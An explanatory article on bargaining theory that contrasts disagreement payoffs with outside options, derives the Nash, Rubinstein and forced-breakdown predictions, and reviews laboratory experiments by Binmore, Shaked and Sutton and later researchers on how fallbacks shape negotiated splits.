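# Experiments on how disagreement points and outside options shape bargaining outcomes

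## Disagreement payoffs, outside options and what theory predicts

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how people divide a gain they can get only by agreeing. For example, a buyer and a seller might haggle over a used car, or a union and an employer might negotiate a wage. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. The car seller can keep the car or accept a dealer's lower offer.

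A better fallback should bring a better deal, but how much better depends on how the fallback comes into play. An *outside option* is a payoff that a bargainer can take by choosing to leave the bargaining, such as a seller's option to go to a dealer instead. A *disagreement payoff* is what a bargainer receives if bargaining fails, whether or not she wanted it to fail, and the two bargainers' disagreement payoffs together form the *disagreement point*. Economists often used the same formula for both kinds of fallback, a practice that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called naive in *An Outside Option Experiment*. They tested the formula in the laboratory against the strategic prediction that an outside option affects the deal only if its holder would really take it, and the strategic prediction did well.

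With payoffs that failure imposes on both sides, the experimental record looks different. People in a strong position do use it, but less than they should according to theory, which Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, describe as a recurring puzzle. To judge either finding one needs to know exactly what the theory predicts, and why it treats the two kinds of fallback so differently. (The answer also matters to anyone who builds a bargaining rule into an AI system that serves several people, since such a rule needs a baseline.)

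### Nash's solution

The standard prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes. Nash measured each person's outcome in utility, a number that represents their preferences, including those between gambles, and set the utility of no cooperation at zero for both.

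Nash then listed conditions that the outcome should meet. No other available deal may be better for both people. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same. If the two would choose a deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. The units of utility are arbitrary, so changing them must not change the deal. The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

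In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. When the two can also use money, and each values it in proportion to its amount, at least over the range at stake, the solution simplifies to an equal money profit for both.

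Since laboratory bargainers divide money, that special case is the one to derive. Call the whole sum the *cake* and set it at 1. Person 1 has disagreement payoff d₁ and person 2 has d₂, with d₁ + d₂ below 1 so that there is something to gain. What remains of the cake after subtracting both, 1 − d₁ − d₂, is the *surplus*. If person 1 gets x₁, person 2 gets 1 − x₁, and Nash's rule picks the x₁ that maximises

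(x₁ − d₁)(1 − x₁ − d₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + d₁ − d₂ − 2x₁ = 0, and so

x₁ = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

This equals d₁ plus half the surplus. The rule is also called *split-the-difference* because each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left.

The formula is linear in both disagreement payoffs. If d₁ rises by ten cents, x₁ rises by five, because person 1's fallback grows by ten cents but her half of the surplus shrinks by five. If d₂ rises by ten cents, x₁ falls by five. The slopes are therefore +1/2 and −1/2. Anbarci and Feltovich add the absolute values of these slopes and call the sum the *combined effect*, which equals 1 here. People who always split the cake equally, whatever their disagreement payoffs, would show a combined effect of 0.

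The combined effect is a more reliable benchmark than either slope alone. Suppose bargaining skill differs, and person 1 takes a fraction θ of the surplus instead of the half predicted by the Nash solution. Then x₁ = d₁ + θ(1 − d₁ − d₂), with slopes of 1 − θ in d₁ and −θ in d₂. For a hard bargainer with θ = 0.7, x₁ rises by only 0.3 per unit of her own disagreement payoff and falls by 0.7 per unit of her opponent's, but the sizes of the two effects still add up to 1. Risk aversion, in the two forms economists most often assume, leaves this total at 1 or raises it.

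The best-known rival to Nash's rule also gives the formula above when two people divide a cake of money. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's conditions with a different set of four and again found a unique solution. Their rule starts from the most that each person could gain if the other got no more than her disagreement payoff, and it gives both people the same fraction of that maximum. This generally leads to a different deal from Nash's. With a cake of money, though, each person's maximum gain is the whole surplus, so receiving the same fraction means gaining the same amount, as under Nash's rule.

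Some theorists disagree with Nash's solution, including Esteban and Sákovics in *Endogenous bargaining power*. In their example, two siblings must split 10 euros and would get 2 and 1 if they fought it out through lawyers. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both predict a split of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics reply that if the siblings settled only those 3 euros and then fought over the other 7, the stronger one would again win twice as much as the other, and that both siblings can foresee this. They therefore predict a split of 6.67 and 3.33. A theory like this gives the fallback more weight than Nash's formula does, so it is further from what experimenters have found.

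Nash's conditions leave out the haggling. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, offered two ways to reach a solution, through axioms and through an explicit model of the negotiation. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, argues that the axioms make no sense without the model. In his view, a bargaining problem has no determinate answer until somebody specifies the procedure, and the Nash solution is only a prediction of what self-interested people would do under certain procedures, not an ethical ideal. Whether or not one accepts this view, the procedure distinguishes disagreement payoffs from outside options.

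### Alternating offers and the option to leave

Most of the later theory builds on Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. Person 1 proposes a split of a cake. Person 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-proposal one round later, and so on without limit. Each round of delay shrinks the cake to a fraction δ of its former value.

In *ECO2030*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, Osborne (2018) starts with shorter versions of the model and builds up to the one with no final round. With a single round, person 2 can only take the offer or get nothing, so person 1 keeps the whole cake. With two rounds, person 2 can refuse and then claim all of the shrunken cake, worth δ, so person 1 has to offer her δ and keeps 1 − δ.

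To solve such a game, theorists look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a pair of plans under which each person does the best she can at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out bluffs, because each person ignores a threat that her opponent would not want to carry out when the time came.

Suppose whoever makes the proposal gets x. A responder who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δx to her today. The current proposer therefore offers her exactly δx, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.53 and the responder about 0.47. As δ approaches 1, so that delay barely reduces the value of a payoff, both shares approach one half.

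In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) use a further argument, by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, to show that there is no other equilibrium. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer can get in any equilibrium. A responder who refuses can get at most δM, so a proposer can always secure 1 − δM, and m is at least 1 − δM. A responder who refuses is also sure of at least δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Substituting each inequality into the other shows that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ).

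Person 2 now has an outside option worth w. When person 1 makes her an offer, she can accept it, refuse it and prepare a counter-proposal, or leave with w, in which case person 1 gets nothing. Her payoff in a round where she makes the proposal is y.

When she faces an offer, waiting is worth δy to her and leaving is worth w. Person 1 therefore has to give her the larger of the two, and he keeps the rest. When it is her turn to propose, he will settle for δ times what he could keep by waiting for his own turn. So

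y = 1 − δ(1 − max(δy, w)).

If w is no larger than δ/(1 + δ), waiting is worth at least as much to person 2 as leaving, so w drops out of the equation. The solution is then the same as in the original game, with y = 1/(1 + δ), and person 2 gets δ/(1 + δ) when she responds to an offer. If w is larger, she gets more by leaving than by waiting, so person 1 offers her exactly w, and she accepts. When delay reduces payoffs only slightly, person 2 therefore gets about one half or w, whichever is larger.

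Economists call this the *outside option principle*, and the corresponding rule for dividing the cake is *deal-me-out*. Under this rule, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the share its holder would get anyway, in which case she gets just its value. If she expects 0.5 from staying, a threat to leave for 0.3 doesn't help her, because her opponent knows she would not go. If the option is worth 0.6, the threat is credible, but her opponent only has to match it to keep her from leaving. If both people have options worth more than they could get by bargaining, they do not reach an agreement.

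This result depends on when person 2 can leave. In the version above, she can leave only after hearing an offer, which gives person 1 a last chance to keep her. Shaked found that if she can instead leave right after person 1 refuses her offer, the game has many equilibria, and "this is my final offer" works as a threat in only some of them. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues link leaving after hearing an offer to face-to-face bargaining, and leaving after a refusal to markets where people close deals quickly over the telephone. They were also worried that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though with a model that is not strictly comparable.

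Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, found another problem, which arises when the outside option is itself a negotiation. The models of the 1980s gave the outside option a fixed value. Suppose instead that a seller can bargain with two buyers, one who values the good at 10 and another who values it at 8. The outside option principle predicts that she will sell to the first buyer at a price of 8, because the second buyer's value of 8 exceeds the 5 she would get from an even split with the first. This is the outcome when the players are very patient and nobody's behaviour depends on who refused what in earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on that history, any price from 5 to 10 can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. An experimenter can avoid this problem by promising a fixed sum of money to a subject who leaves, so that the older theory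 applies unchanged.

### Forced breakdown

Now suppose that nobody can leave and delay itself doesn't reduce payoffs, but after each refusal, bargaining ends for good with probability p. For instance, a competitor might win the contract that two firms are negotiating over. Neither side chooses this *forced breakdown*, which gives persons 1 and 2 fixed payoffs b₁ and b₂. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed this game alongside the one in which delay reduces payoffs.

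Let x be person 1's share when he proposes and y his share when person 2 proposes. As before, each proposer offers the other just what the other could expect from refusing:

y = (1 − p)x + pb₁

1 − x = (1 − p)(1 − y) + pb₂.

Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − b₂ + (1 − p)b₁)/(2 − p). As p approaches zero, x approaches (1 + b₁ − b₂)/2, which is Nash's formula with the breakdown payoffs in place of the disagreement payoffs.

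Breakdown payoffs keep their full effect even as the risk of receiving them vanishes, and the two equations show why. The first can be rearranged as y − b₁ = (1 − p)(x − b₁), so person 1's gain over his breakdown payoff when person 2 proposes is 1 − p times his gain when he proposes. By the second equation, the same factor applies to person 2's gain when person 1 proposes. The product of the two gains is therefore the same whoever proposes. As p falls towards zero, the two proposals move towards each other, and they can meet only at the split with the largest product, which is the one Nash's rule selects.

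Osborne contrasts breakdown payoffs with outside options. When negotiations may break down, a bargainer who refuses an offer risks being forced to accept b. A higher b makes refusing less risky for her, so it always improves her deal, even if b is far below the share she expects. An outside option below that share does not improve her deal, because she would never choose to take it.

The 1986 paper by Binmore and colleagues therefore recommends Nash's formula, provided that one uses "the proper disagreement point". If people agree because they might otherwise face a breakdown, the proper point is the pair of breakdown payoffs. If they agree because they want to avoid delay, it is the pair of payoffs they would get from bargaining forever without agreeing, which is zero for both in the models above. The outside options are not the proper point in either case.

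Real negotiations and some experiments combine both pressures, discounting and the risk of breakdown. For that case, the survey by Binmore and colleagues sets the disagreement payoff in Nash's solution to the breakdown payoff b multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which breakdowns arrive and ρ is the rate at which bargainers discount the future. If the two rates are equal, the breakdown payoff counts for half its value, so an extra dollar of it should raise the holder's share by 25 cents instead of 50. If an experimenter shrinks the cake and also ends the bargaining at random, even perfectly rational subjects will therefore respond less to the breakdown payoff than the unadjusted formula implies.

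### One cake under both rules

Take a cake of 10 dollars. One bargainer has a fallback of 0, 3 or 6 dollars, and the other has none.

| Fallback | Share under split-the-difference | Share under deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | about 5 |
| 3 | 6.50 | about 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |

With a fallback of 3 the surplus is 7, and split-the-difference gives the holder 3 plus half of 7. With a fallback of 6 the surplus is 4, and she gets 6 plus 2. Under deal-me-out the 3 dollars are worth less than the 5 she would get anyway, so they make no difference. The 6 dollars are worth more, and she gets exactly 6. (The word "about" allows for the small advantage of moving first. With δ at 0.9, a responder whose option does not bind gets 4.74.)

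The two rules give the same prediction when the fallback is zero, and their predictions converge again as it approaches the whole cake. They differ most when the fallback is half the cake, where split-the-difference gives 7.50 dollars and deal-me-out gives 5. An experiment meant to distinguish them should therefore use fallbacks near half the cake. With a fallback of 1 dollar, the predictions would differ by only 50 cents, which ordinary variation between subjects could easily hide.

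The two rules also differ in how the holder's share responds to her fallback. Under split-the-difference, her share rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar of fallback. Under deal-me-out, it stays flat until her fallback reaches 5 dollars, then rises dollar for dollar. When her fallback is above half the cake, her share under deal-me-out responds by 1 to her own fallback and by 0 to her opponent's. The total response is 1, the same as under Nash's formula, so an experimenter has to look at the two slopes separately to know which rule subjects are following.

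### The Nash demand game and the unstructured bargaining game

Alternating offers are convenient for theorists, but many experiments on disagreement payoffs use simpler procedures, which favour neither side. Anbarci and Feltovich describe two of these procedures.

In the *Nash demand game*, both people name a demand at the same time, without talking. If the demands add up to no more than the cake, each person gets what she demanded, and any remainder is lost. If they add up to more, both get their disagreement payoffs and cannot revise their demands.

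The game has many equilibria, meaning pairs of demands such that neither person could do better by changing only her own. Any split that uses up the cake and gives both people at least their disagreement payoffs is an equilibrium. If person 1 asked for more, the demands would no longer fit and she would drop to d₁, and if she asked for less, she would get less. The same holds for person 2. With a cake of 10 and disagreement payoffs of 3 and 0, person 1's share could be anything from 3 to 10. The equal split is also an equilibrium unless one person's disagreement payoff exceeds half the cake, which Anbarci and Feltovich call *dominant bargaining power*. The game also has wasteful equilibria, in which both people demand so much that neither could gain by giving way, so both get only their disagreement payoffs.

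Theorists have proposed two ways to single out one split. Nash's was to add a little uncertainty about the size of the cake. Let P be the probability that the demands x₁ and x₂ fit. Person 1's expected payoff is d₁ + (x₁ − d₁)P. Asking for slightly more raises what she gains if the demands fit but lowers the chance that they do, and at her best demand the two effects cancel. Person 2 faces the same trade-off with x₂ − d₂. If P depends only on the sum of the demands, an extra cent lowers it equally whoever asks for it. Both trade-offs can then balance only if x₁ − d₁ equals x₂ − d₂, which means the two people split the surplus over their disagreement payoffs evenly. This result holds as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. Binmore defends adding uncertainty on the grounds that nothing in life is ever certain.

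The other way is *risk dominance*, a criterion that Harsanyi and Selten proposed in 1988 for choosing between equilibria. Roughly, it selects the equilibrium that people would be more willing to play when they are unsure what the other person will do. In the earlier example, with a cake of 10 and disagreement payoffs of 3 and 0, the two people might waver between the equal split and the split-the-difference outcome of 6.50 and 3.50.

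For the person with 3 to fall back on, demanding 5 is safe because it is compatible with either demand the other person might make. Demanding 6.50 pays 6.50 if he asks for 3.50, and 3 if their demands clash, so it is the better choice if she is more than 57 per cent sure that he will ask for 3.50. For the person with no fallback, the safe demand is 3.50. Demanding 5 pays 5 or nothing, so he needs to be more than 70 per cent sure that she will ask for only 5. Because he has more to lose from a clash, the uneven split is the less risky one for the pair to aim at. For any two splits of the cake, this comparison always favours the one with the larger product of gains, and Nash's solution is the split with the largest product of all. Here the products are 12.25 for the uneven split and 10 for the equal one.

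Both arguments identify the even split of the surplus as the equilibrium a careful theorist would pick, but they don't show that two strangers at computer terminals will find it. An equal split of the whole cake is also an equilibrium, and it is much easier to think of.

In the *unstructured bargaining game*, two people have a fixed and known amount of time to agree on a split. Either can propose any split at any time, as often as she likes, and either can accept the other's proposal. The first proposal accepted determines the split. If both accept at the same instant, the computer picks one of the two proposals at random. The cake does not shrink while they bargain. If time runs out without an agreement, both get their disagreement payoffs. Accidental disagreement is much less likely than in the demand game, because each person can see the other's proposals and respond to them.

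Without further assumptions, that freedom makes the game too complicated for the methods that solve alternating offers, so Anbarci and Feltovich use axiomatic solutions instead. With money and risk-neutral bargainers, all the well-known ones give x₁ = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so the predicted slopes and the combined effect are the same as in the demand game. The support for the prediction is different, however. The proof that led from breakdown payoffs to Nash's formula in the 1986 model relies on random breakdown, so it does not carry over to a deadline that everyone can see coming. If one person could be sure of making the last proposal before time ran out, she could, like Osborne's one-round proposer, offer the other barely more than his disagreement payoff. To guard against this, both sides can propose until the end.

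## The outside option experiment of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton

To predict a wage with Nash's formula, an economist must choose a disagreement point. An obvious choice is what the worker and the firm would each get if they parted. Binmore and colleagues, in their survey of bargaining models, describe this choice as commonplace in work on wage negotiations. Suppose an hour of a worker's time brings a firm £7, the firm has nobody else to hire, and the worker could earn £2 an hour elsewhere. The formula gives her the £2 plus half of the remaining £5, or £4.50.

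Under the outside option principle, the worker gets about £3.50, and her wage would be the same if the other job paid £3 instead of £2. In the survey, the disagreement point for bargaining during a strike is what each side receives while it lasts.

Both methods give a definite number, so an experiment can compare them. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton ran one in the 1980s. Binmore and colleagues first circulated it as a London School of Economics working paper in 1985, four years before the published version, and Binmore reprinted it with a commentary in his 2007 book *Does Game Theory Work?*

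### The game and its predictions

As the design is usually described, two people bargained over £7 by alternating offers, and each refusal cut the sum by 10%. Player 2, who responded to the first offer, had an outside option worth £0, £2 or £4. In the model behind the experiment, she can take this option only immediately after refusing an offer, and its value shrinks at the same rate as the sum, so she gains nothing by waiting to take it.

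If player 2 refuses an offer and stays, the cake shrinks to £6.30 and it is her turn to propose. With a discount factor of 0.9, a proposer keeps about 53 per cent, or £3.32 here. With the £2 option, she would get less by leaving, so player 1 can ignore the option and offer her £3.32. With the £4 option, she would rather leave than stay, so player 1 has to offer her £4. He still does better this way, keeping £3 instead of getting nothing if she left.

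| Player 2's option | Deal-me-out | Split-the-difference | Equal split, unless the option is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.32 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £3.32 | £4.50 | £3.50 |
| £4 | £4.00 | £5.50 | £4.00 |

The amounts are player 2's predicted share, and the deal-me-out column includes the small disadvantage of not moving first. (The last column comes up again below.)

When player 2 has no outside option, the deal-me-out and split-the-difference predictions are only 18p apart, so that game serves mainly as a control. The £2 game is the main test of whether an option can be irrelevant, because a rise of about a pound in player 2's share would count against the strategic theory. In the £4 game, both rules predict that the option increases her share, but by different amounts.

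Strategic theory also predicts that player 2 never takes the option, even when it is worth £4, because player 1 matches it. If she did leave with £4, the pair would lose the other £3.

Binmore and colleagues concluded that the strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one. The two predictions are more than a pound apart in the £2 game and £1.50 apart in the £4 game, so one can be clearly more accurate than the other even if many deals match neither. The result still counts against the modelling habit that the experiment set out to test. An economist who put the outside options into Nash's formula would have predicted these deals less accurately than one who first asked whether player 2 would really leave.

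### Why a small response is not a failure to bargain

On the strategic analysis, a bargainer with a £2 outside option who settles for £3.32 has not failed to use her bargaining power, because a threat to leave for £2 would be a bluff. Someone who expected her to get £4.50 would record a shortfall of £1.18, and could easily misread it as evidence that people are too timid or too kind to use their power.

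A statistical analysis can lead to the same mistake. Suppose every subject followed deal-me-out exactly, so that player 2 got £3.32, £3.32 and £4 in the three games. A straight line fitted to those points rises by 17p for each extra pound of outside option, about a third of the 50p that Nash's formula predicts. An analyst who looked only at the slope might report that people make far too little use of a good outside option, although nobody in this example gave up money they could have had.

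To show kindness, a player would have to give up money that the rules of the game let them keep. For instance, a player 2 with the £4 option might accept £3.50, or a player 1 might offer £4.50 to a player 2 who could get only £2 by leaving.

The success of the prediction also doesn't show that subjects reasoned like game theorists. In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) accept that the evidence from bargaining games with a fixed number of rounds is firmly against the idea that subjects work backwards from the end. But they note that Rubinstein's theory, which has no last round, does rather well when both players are equally patient. They suggest that people reach the predicted outcome by trial and error, treating tomorrow as if it will resemble today.

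That could work as follows with a £7 cake and no outside option. Suppose proposers have lately been keeping half. A responder who refuses can then expect half of the remaining £6.30, or £3.15, so a proposer can offer her slightly more than that and keep almost £3.85. Once proposers keep £3.85, or 55 per cent, a responder who refuses can expect 55 per cent of £6.30, or about £3.47, so the next proposer can keep only about £3.53. The swings slowly get smaller and settle at the equilibrium split of £3.68 for the proposer and £3.32 for the responder, without anyone having to think more than one round ahead.

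A £4 option requires even less reasoning. Player 2 only has to notice that £4 is more than player 1 is offering, and a player 1 who once got nothing because he offered too little knows to offer more next time.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to other games. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, combined the main features of earlier experiments. They varied the discount factors, the outside options, the probability of termination, and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often failed to collect all the money available. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

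Even there, when the theory predicted that behaviour would differ between two games, behaviour tended to differ in the predicted direction. But predicting the direction is a weaker achievement than predicting the amounts, so the 1989 experiment is better evidence about which of two rules to use in a game like its own than about how closely bargainers in general follow strategic theory.

### Did the subjects simply split equally?

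A much simpler explanation of the 1989 result is that subjects may have divided the cake equally because that seemed fair or was the first thing they thought of, and moved away from equality only when player 2 could do better by walking out. The last column of the table gives this prediction, which differs from deal-me-out by 18p in the first two games and matches it in the third.

That 18p is less than 3 per cent of the cake. It comes entirely from the advantage of making the first proposal, and it would disappear if subjects rounded their offers to the nearest 50p. Refusing an unequal offer on principle would not help player 2 either. If she turned down £3.32 and then got half of the shrunken cake, she would get only £3.15.

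A cruder version of the equal-split theory, in which people insist on half regardless of the option, is easier to test. It requires player 2 in the £4 game to accept £3.50 when she can leave with £4. If she leaves, player 1 gets nothing, so even a player 1 who believes in equal splits has a reason to offer £4 in the next game. After a few rounds, his offers would be indistinguishable from those of a player who had never cared about equality.

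The 1989 design therefore cannot distinguish a strategic bargainer from one who splits equally whenever that is possible. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, describe deal-me-out as the deal closest to an equal division among those that give both people at least their fallback. Fairness with a minimum for each side is thus enough to produce the rule. Strategic theory predicts nearly the same deal when two people are equally patient and lose little by waiting, because their bargaining strength is then almost equal.

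Changing how patient the players are would pull the two explanations apart. If each refusal halved the cake, a proposer in the game without options would keep two thirds of it, and a responder with an option of £3 would get £3 instead of an equal £3.50. Alternatively, the players could have different discount factors. When player 1 has δ₁ and player 2 has δ₂, player 1's share as the first proposer is

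(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, player 1's predicted share is about 0.71, so £7 would be split into £5 and £2. An equal split would now differ from the prediction by £1.50 instead of 18p.

Experiments that test whether people bargain strategically or split equally have given mixed results. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, used alternating-offer games with a fixed number of rounds. In the two-round games, they reproduced Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's finding that people do not simply split equally. According to Navarro and Veszteg, behaviour across the whole set of games was very regular but fitted neither the strategic theory nor equal division.

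Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson used unequal discount factors in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*. As Binmore and Swierzbinski describe the experiment, the possible deals included 8 for player I and 2 for player II, and 4 for each. Subjects played eight practice rounds against a computer programmed to accustom them to one of these deals, then 16 games against each other. With discount factors of 0.9 for player I and 0.8 for player II, Rubinstein's theory predicts 8 and 2. If the discount factors are swapped, it predicts 4 each.

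Subjects who had become used to a deal favouring player I moved steadily towards 4 each when the theory predicted that split. When the theory predicted 8 and 2, subjects trained on the unequal deal stayed at around 7 and 2.5, and those trained on equality moved little in player I's favour. Proposers used the advantage of making the offer, but the best-fitting model also had to include a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Learning, rationality and fairness all mattered. In the 1989 games, fairness and strategy favoured similar deals, at least when the option was worth £0 or £2, so it was easier for the theory to predict behaviour.

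Binmore and Swierzbinski think a small departure from self-interest can account for this. In their model, some people start out fixed on a fair outcome and switch to strategic play only after seeing proposals refused. Such people can shift the deals considerably, even if all of them eventually learn. In their own bargaining experiments, roughly one subject in ten seemed unaffected by strategic considerations.

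More recent evidence is more favorable to the strategic account. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) let subjects exchange offers quickly but postponed their payment by a week or a month for every round of disagreement. They randomly assigned subjects different delays, and both bargainers knew them. Patience was a significant source of bargaining power, which could not happen if everyone split equally no matter what.

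But people also choose equality when they lose almost nothing by delaying. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) had pairs negotiate over $30 by alternating offers. There was no time limit, and the amount did not shrink over time. In one treatment, agreements were binding and player A could opt out, which gave A $10 and player B nothing. Split-the-difference predicts $20 for A and $10 for B. Of the 24 pairs, 22 agreed on $15 each. A got $16 in one of the remaining pairs and $10 in the other.

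The $10 had almost no effect, although it was a third of the cake, a slightly larger share than £2 is of £7. Rubinstein's argument for a near-equal split relies on bargainers losing something from delay, but here they lost only time when a proposal was refused. Responders nevertheless accepted 14 of the 15 opening proposals for an equal split and none of the nine others. The bargainers seem to have relied on a shared idea of the right deal more than on calculating what the other could gain by waiting.

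To find out how strong that idea is, one has to test it where people must give up earnings to achieve equality. Navarro and Veszteg did this with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students, who bargained as owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could chat, exchange proposals or quit at any time. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily eggs were taxed, and how many hens the owner received without an agreement. In five of the 12 situations, equal earnings would have left one person with less than she could get by disagreeing.

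Equal deals became much less common in those five situations, and most of the other agreements gave both people at least their fallback. But a significant fraction of pairs still split equally, so one person in each of those pairs accepted less than she could have had by quitting. This contradicts both strategic theory and an equal-split rule that guarantees each person at least their fallback. Over all 12 situations, equal division was the most frequent agreement, while deal-me-out was on average the closest to what people agreed and Nash's solution predicted agreements poorly.

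How often people agree to an equal split seems to depend on how much one of them would have to give up. Equal deals were rare where that was 62 per cent or more of her fallback, and in the remaining situations it was at most 44 per cent. In the 1989 game, an equal split would have cost the holder of the £4 option only 50p, an eighth of what she could get by leaving.

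## Tests that separate chosen exits from forced breakdown

One way to tell strategic bargaining from equal splitting is to keep both fallbacks fixed and change only how the bargainers come to receive them. Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, compared a payoff that a bargainer chooses to take with the same payoff imposed by a breakdown. Because the amounts are identical, only a theory that takes the procedure into account predicts different deals. A fairness rule based only on the amounts predicts the same deal in both cases, whether it splits the whole cake equally or just the surplus.

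The predicted difference between chosen exits and forced breakdown is large. Suppose two people bargain over $10, and player 2 has a fallback of $4 while player 1 has none. If player 2 can leave after hearing an offer, and each refusal shrinks the remaining sum by 10 per cent, she gets $4.74 as the responder in Rubinstein's model, the same as she would without a fallback. Now suppose the sum stays the same, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that bargaining ends, with $4 for her and nothing for player 1. The equations for forced breakdown then give her $6.84, which is $2.10 more than she would get without a fallback.

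The theory predicts immediate agreement in both games. A pair that ends up with its fallbacks misses out on $6, so an experimenter should count the failures as well as record the terms of the deals.

### Profitable deals that bargainers miss

In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995), Ken Binmore, Chris Proulx, Larry Samuelson and Joe Swierzbinski study bargaining failures with an experiment based on what they call the Outside Option Game. Player I claims a share of a cake. At the same time, player II either makes a claim or opts out. If she opts out, she receives a fixed payment and player I gets nothing. If she stays and the claims add up to less than the cake, each player receives their own claim plus half of the remainder. If the claims add up to more than the cake, both get nothing.

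The important change from alternating offers is that player II has to decide whether to leave before she knows what player I wants. With a cake of $10 and an opt-out payment of $6, deal-me-out gives her exactly $6. But if she expects player I to claim $4, she can either leave with a certain $6 or stay and claim $6, getting nothing if he claims more than $4. Even a slight doubt is enough to make her leave. If she expects him to claim only $2, she can claim $8, but staying is better only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that the two claims will total no more than $10.

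Player I can't reassure player II by claiming less, because she doesn't see his claim before deciding whether to leave. If she leaves, he gets nothing whatever he claimed. His claim matters only if she stays, and then he wants the largest claim that fits within the $10 alongside hers. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which player I claims more than $4, player II leaves with $6, and the deal is lost. Neither could do better by changing only their own choice. The game also has equilibria in which they share the whole $10 and she gets at least $6.

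In the published version, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) report that subjects often failed to reach efficient outcomes. They contrast this with the long-standing assumption in economics that people will exploit any gains from trade. Their model explains the losses as an equilibrium reached in an imperfect world, rather than as a result of stubbornness or spite. Player II may leave because she understands that player I is likely to ask for too much.

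Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) studied bargaining in which people exchange offers over time and some players are obstinate, meaning they are committed to an aggressive demand. Without outside options, a rational bargainer has a reason to imitate obstinate players and wait for the other side to give in. With outside options, theory predicts that two rational bargainers will agree at once. In the experiment, outside options reduced imitation and sped up agreement, but only if subjects shared a belief about what counted as obstinate. Subjects also used the options too often, and efficiency was no better than without them. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness.

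The prediction that people never take an outside option is weaker than the prediction about the terms they agree on. A bargainer might respond correctly to the value of her option and still reject a profitable deal.

### Agreements that nothing enforces

Dufwenberg and colleagues asked whether a fallback has a different effect when people can break the deal afterwards. The $10 opt-out described earlier comes from this experiment, in which 308 students at the University of Arizona each played once. Player A chooses between Out and In. If A chooses Out, the players get their fallbacks, either $10 for A and nothing for B, or $5 each. If A chooses In, player B divides $30 as he likes. A purely selfish B would keep all of it, so a selfish A would choose Out.

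Before playing, most pairs negotiated over what each would do. Some made binding deals. The others made informal ones, so B could promise A $15 and then keep the $30.

With binding deals, split-the-difference predicts that A gets $20 when the fallbacks favour her and $15 when they are $5 each, while deal-me-out predicts $15 in both cases. A's average share was $14.83 and $14.52, respectively. Shifting $5 of fallback from B to A therefore raised her share by 31 cents, rather than the $5 that split-the-difference predicts, for a combined effect of about 0.06.

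A defender of split-the-difference could object that these players did not expect to end up with Out if they failed to agree. The results give this objection some support. Only two pairs with binding deals failed to agree, and in both, A then chose In. One B kept $20 and the other kept everything. In control games with no negotiation, 17 of 26 A players chose In when Out paid them $10, and 23 of 25 did so when it paid $5. Across all control games, average earnings were about $10.20 for A and $12.90 for B with the unequal fallbacks, and about $8.40 for A and $20 for B with the equal ones.

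Even with these averages as the disagreement payoffs, split-the-difference does not match the results. It would give A about $13.70 in one game and $9.20 in the other, but the negotiated deals differed by much less.

The informal agreements required some new theory. Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that honest people keep their promises but find it unpleasant to resist the temptation to break them, and that they consider this discomfort when deciding what to promise. Suppose that handing over $15 he could have kept feels to B like losing $12. With a fallback of zero, he gains $15 from an equal split, so he still comes out ahead. With a fallback of $5, he gains only $10, which is less than the $12, so he will want more than half.

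The agreements went in this direction. With the fallbacks that favoured A, 21 of 24 pairs agreed on an equal split, and none agreed to give B more than half. With $5 fallbacks for both players, 18 of the 26 pairs who agreed that A should choose In split the money equally, and the other eight gave B between $16 and $24. Dufwenberg and colleagues conclude that deal-me-out, with an allowance for temptation, fits best among the four models they tested. The allowance for temptation is less secure than the rest of this conclusion, because four of the 25 binding deals with $5 fallbacks also gave B more than half, even though a binding deal leaves B no temptation to resist.

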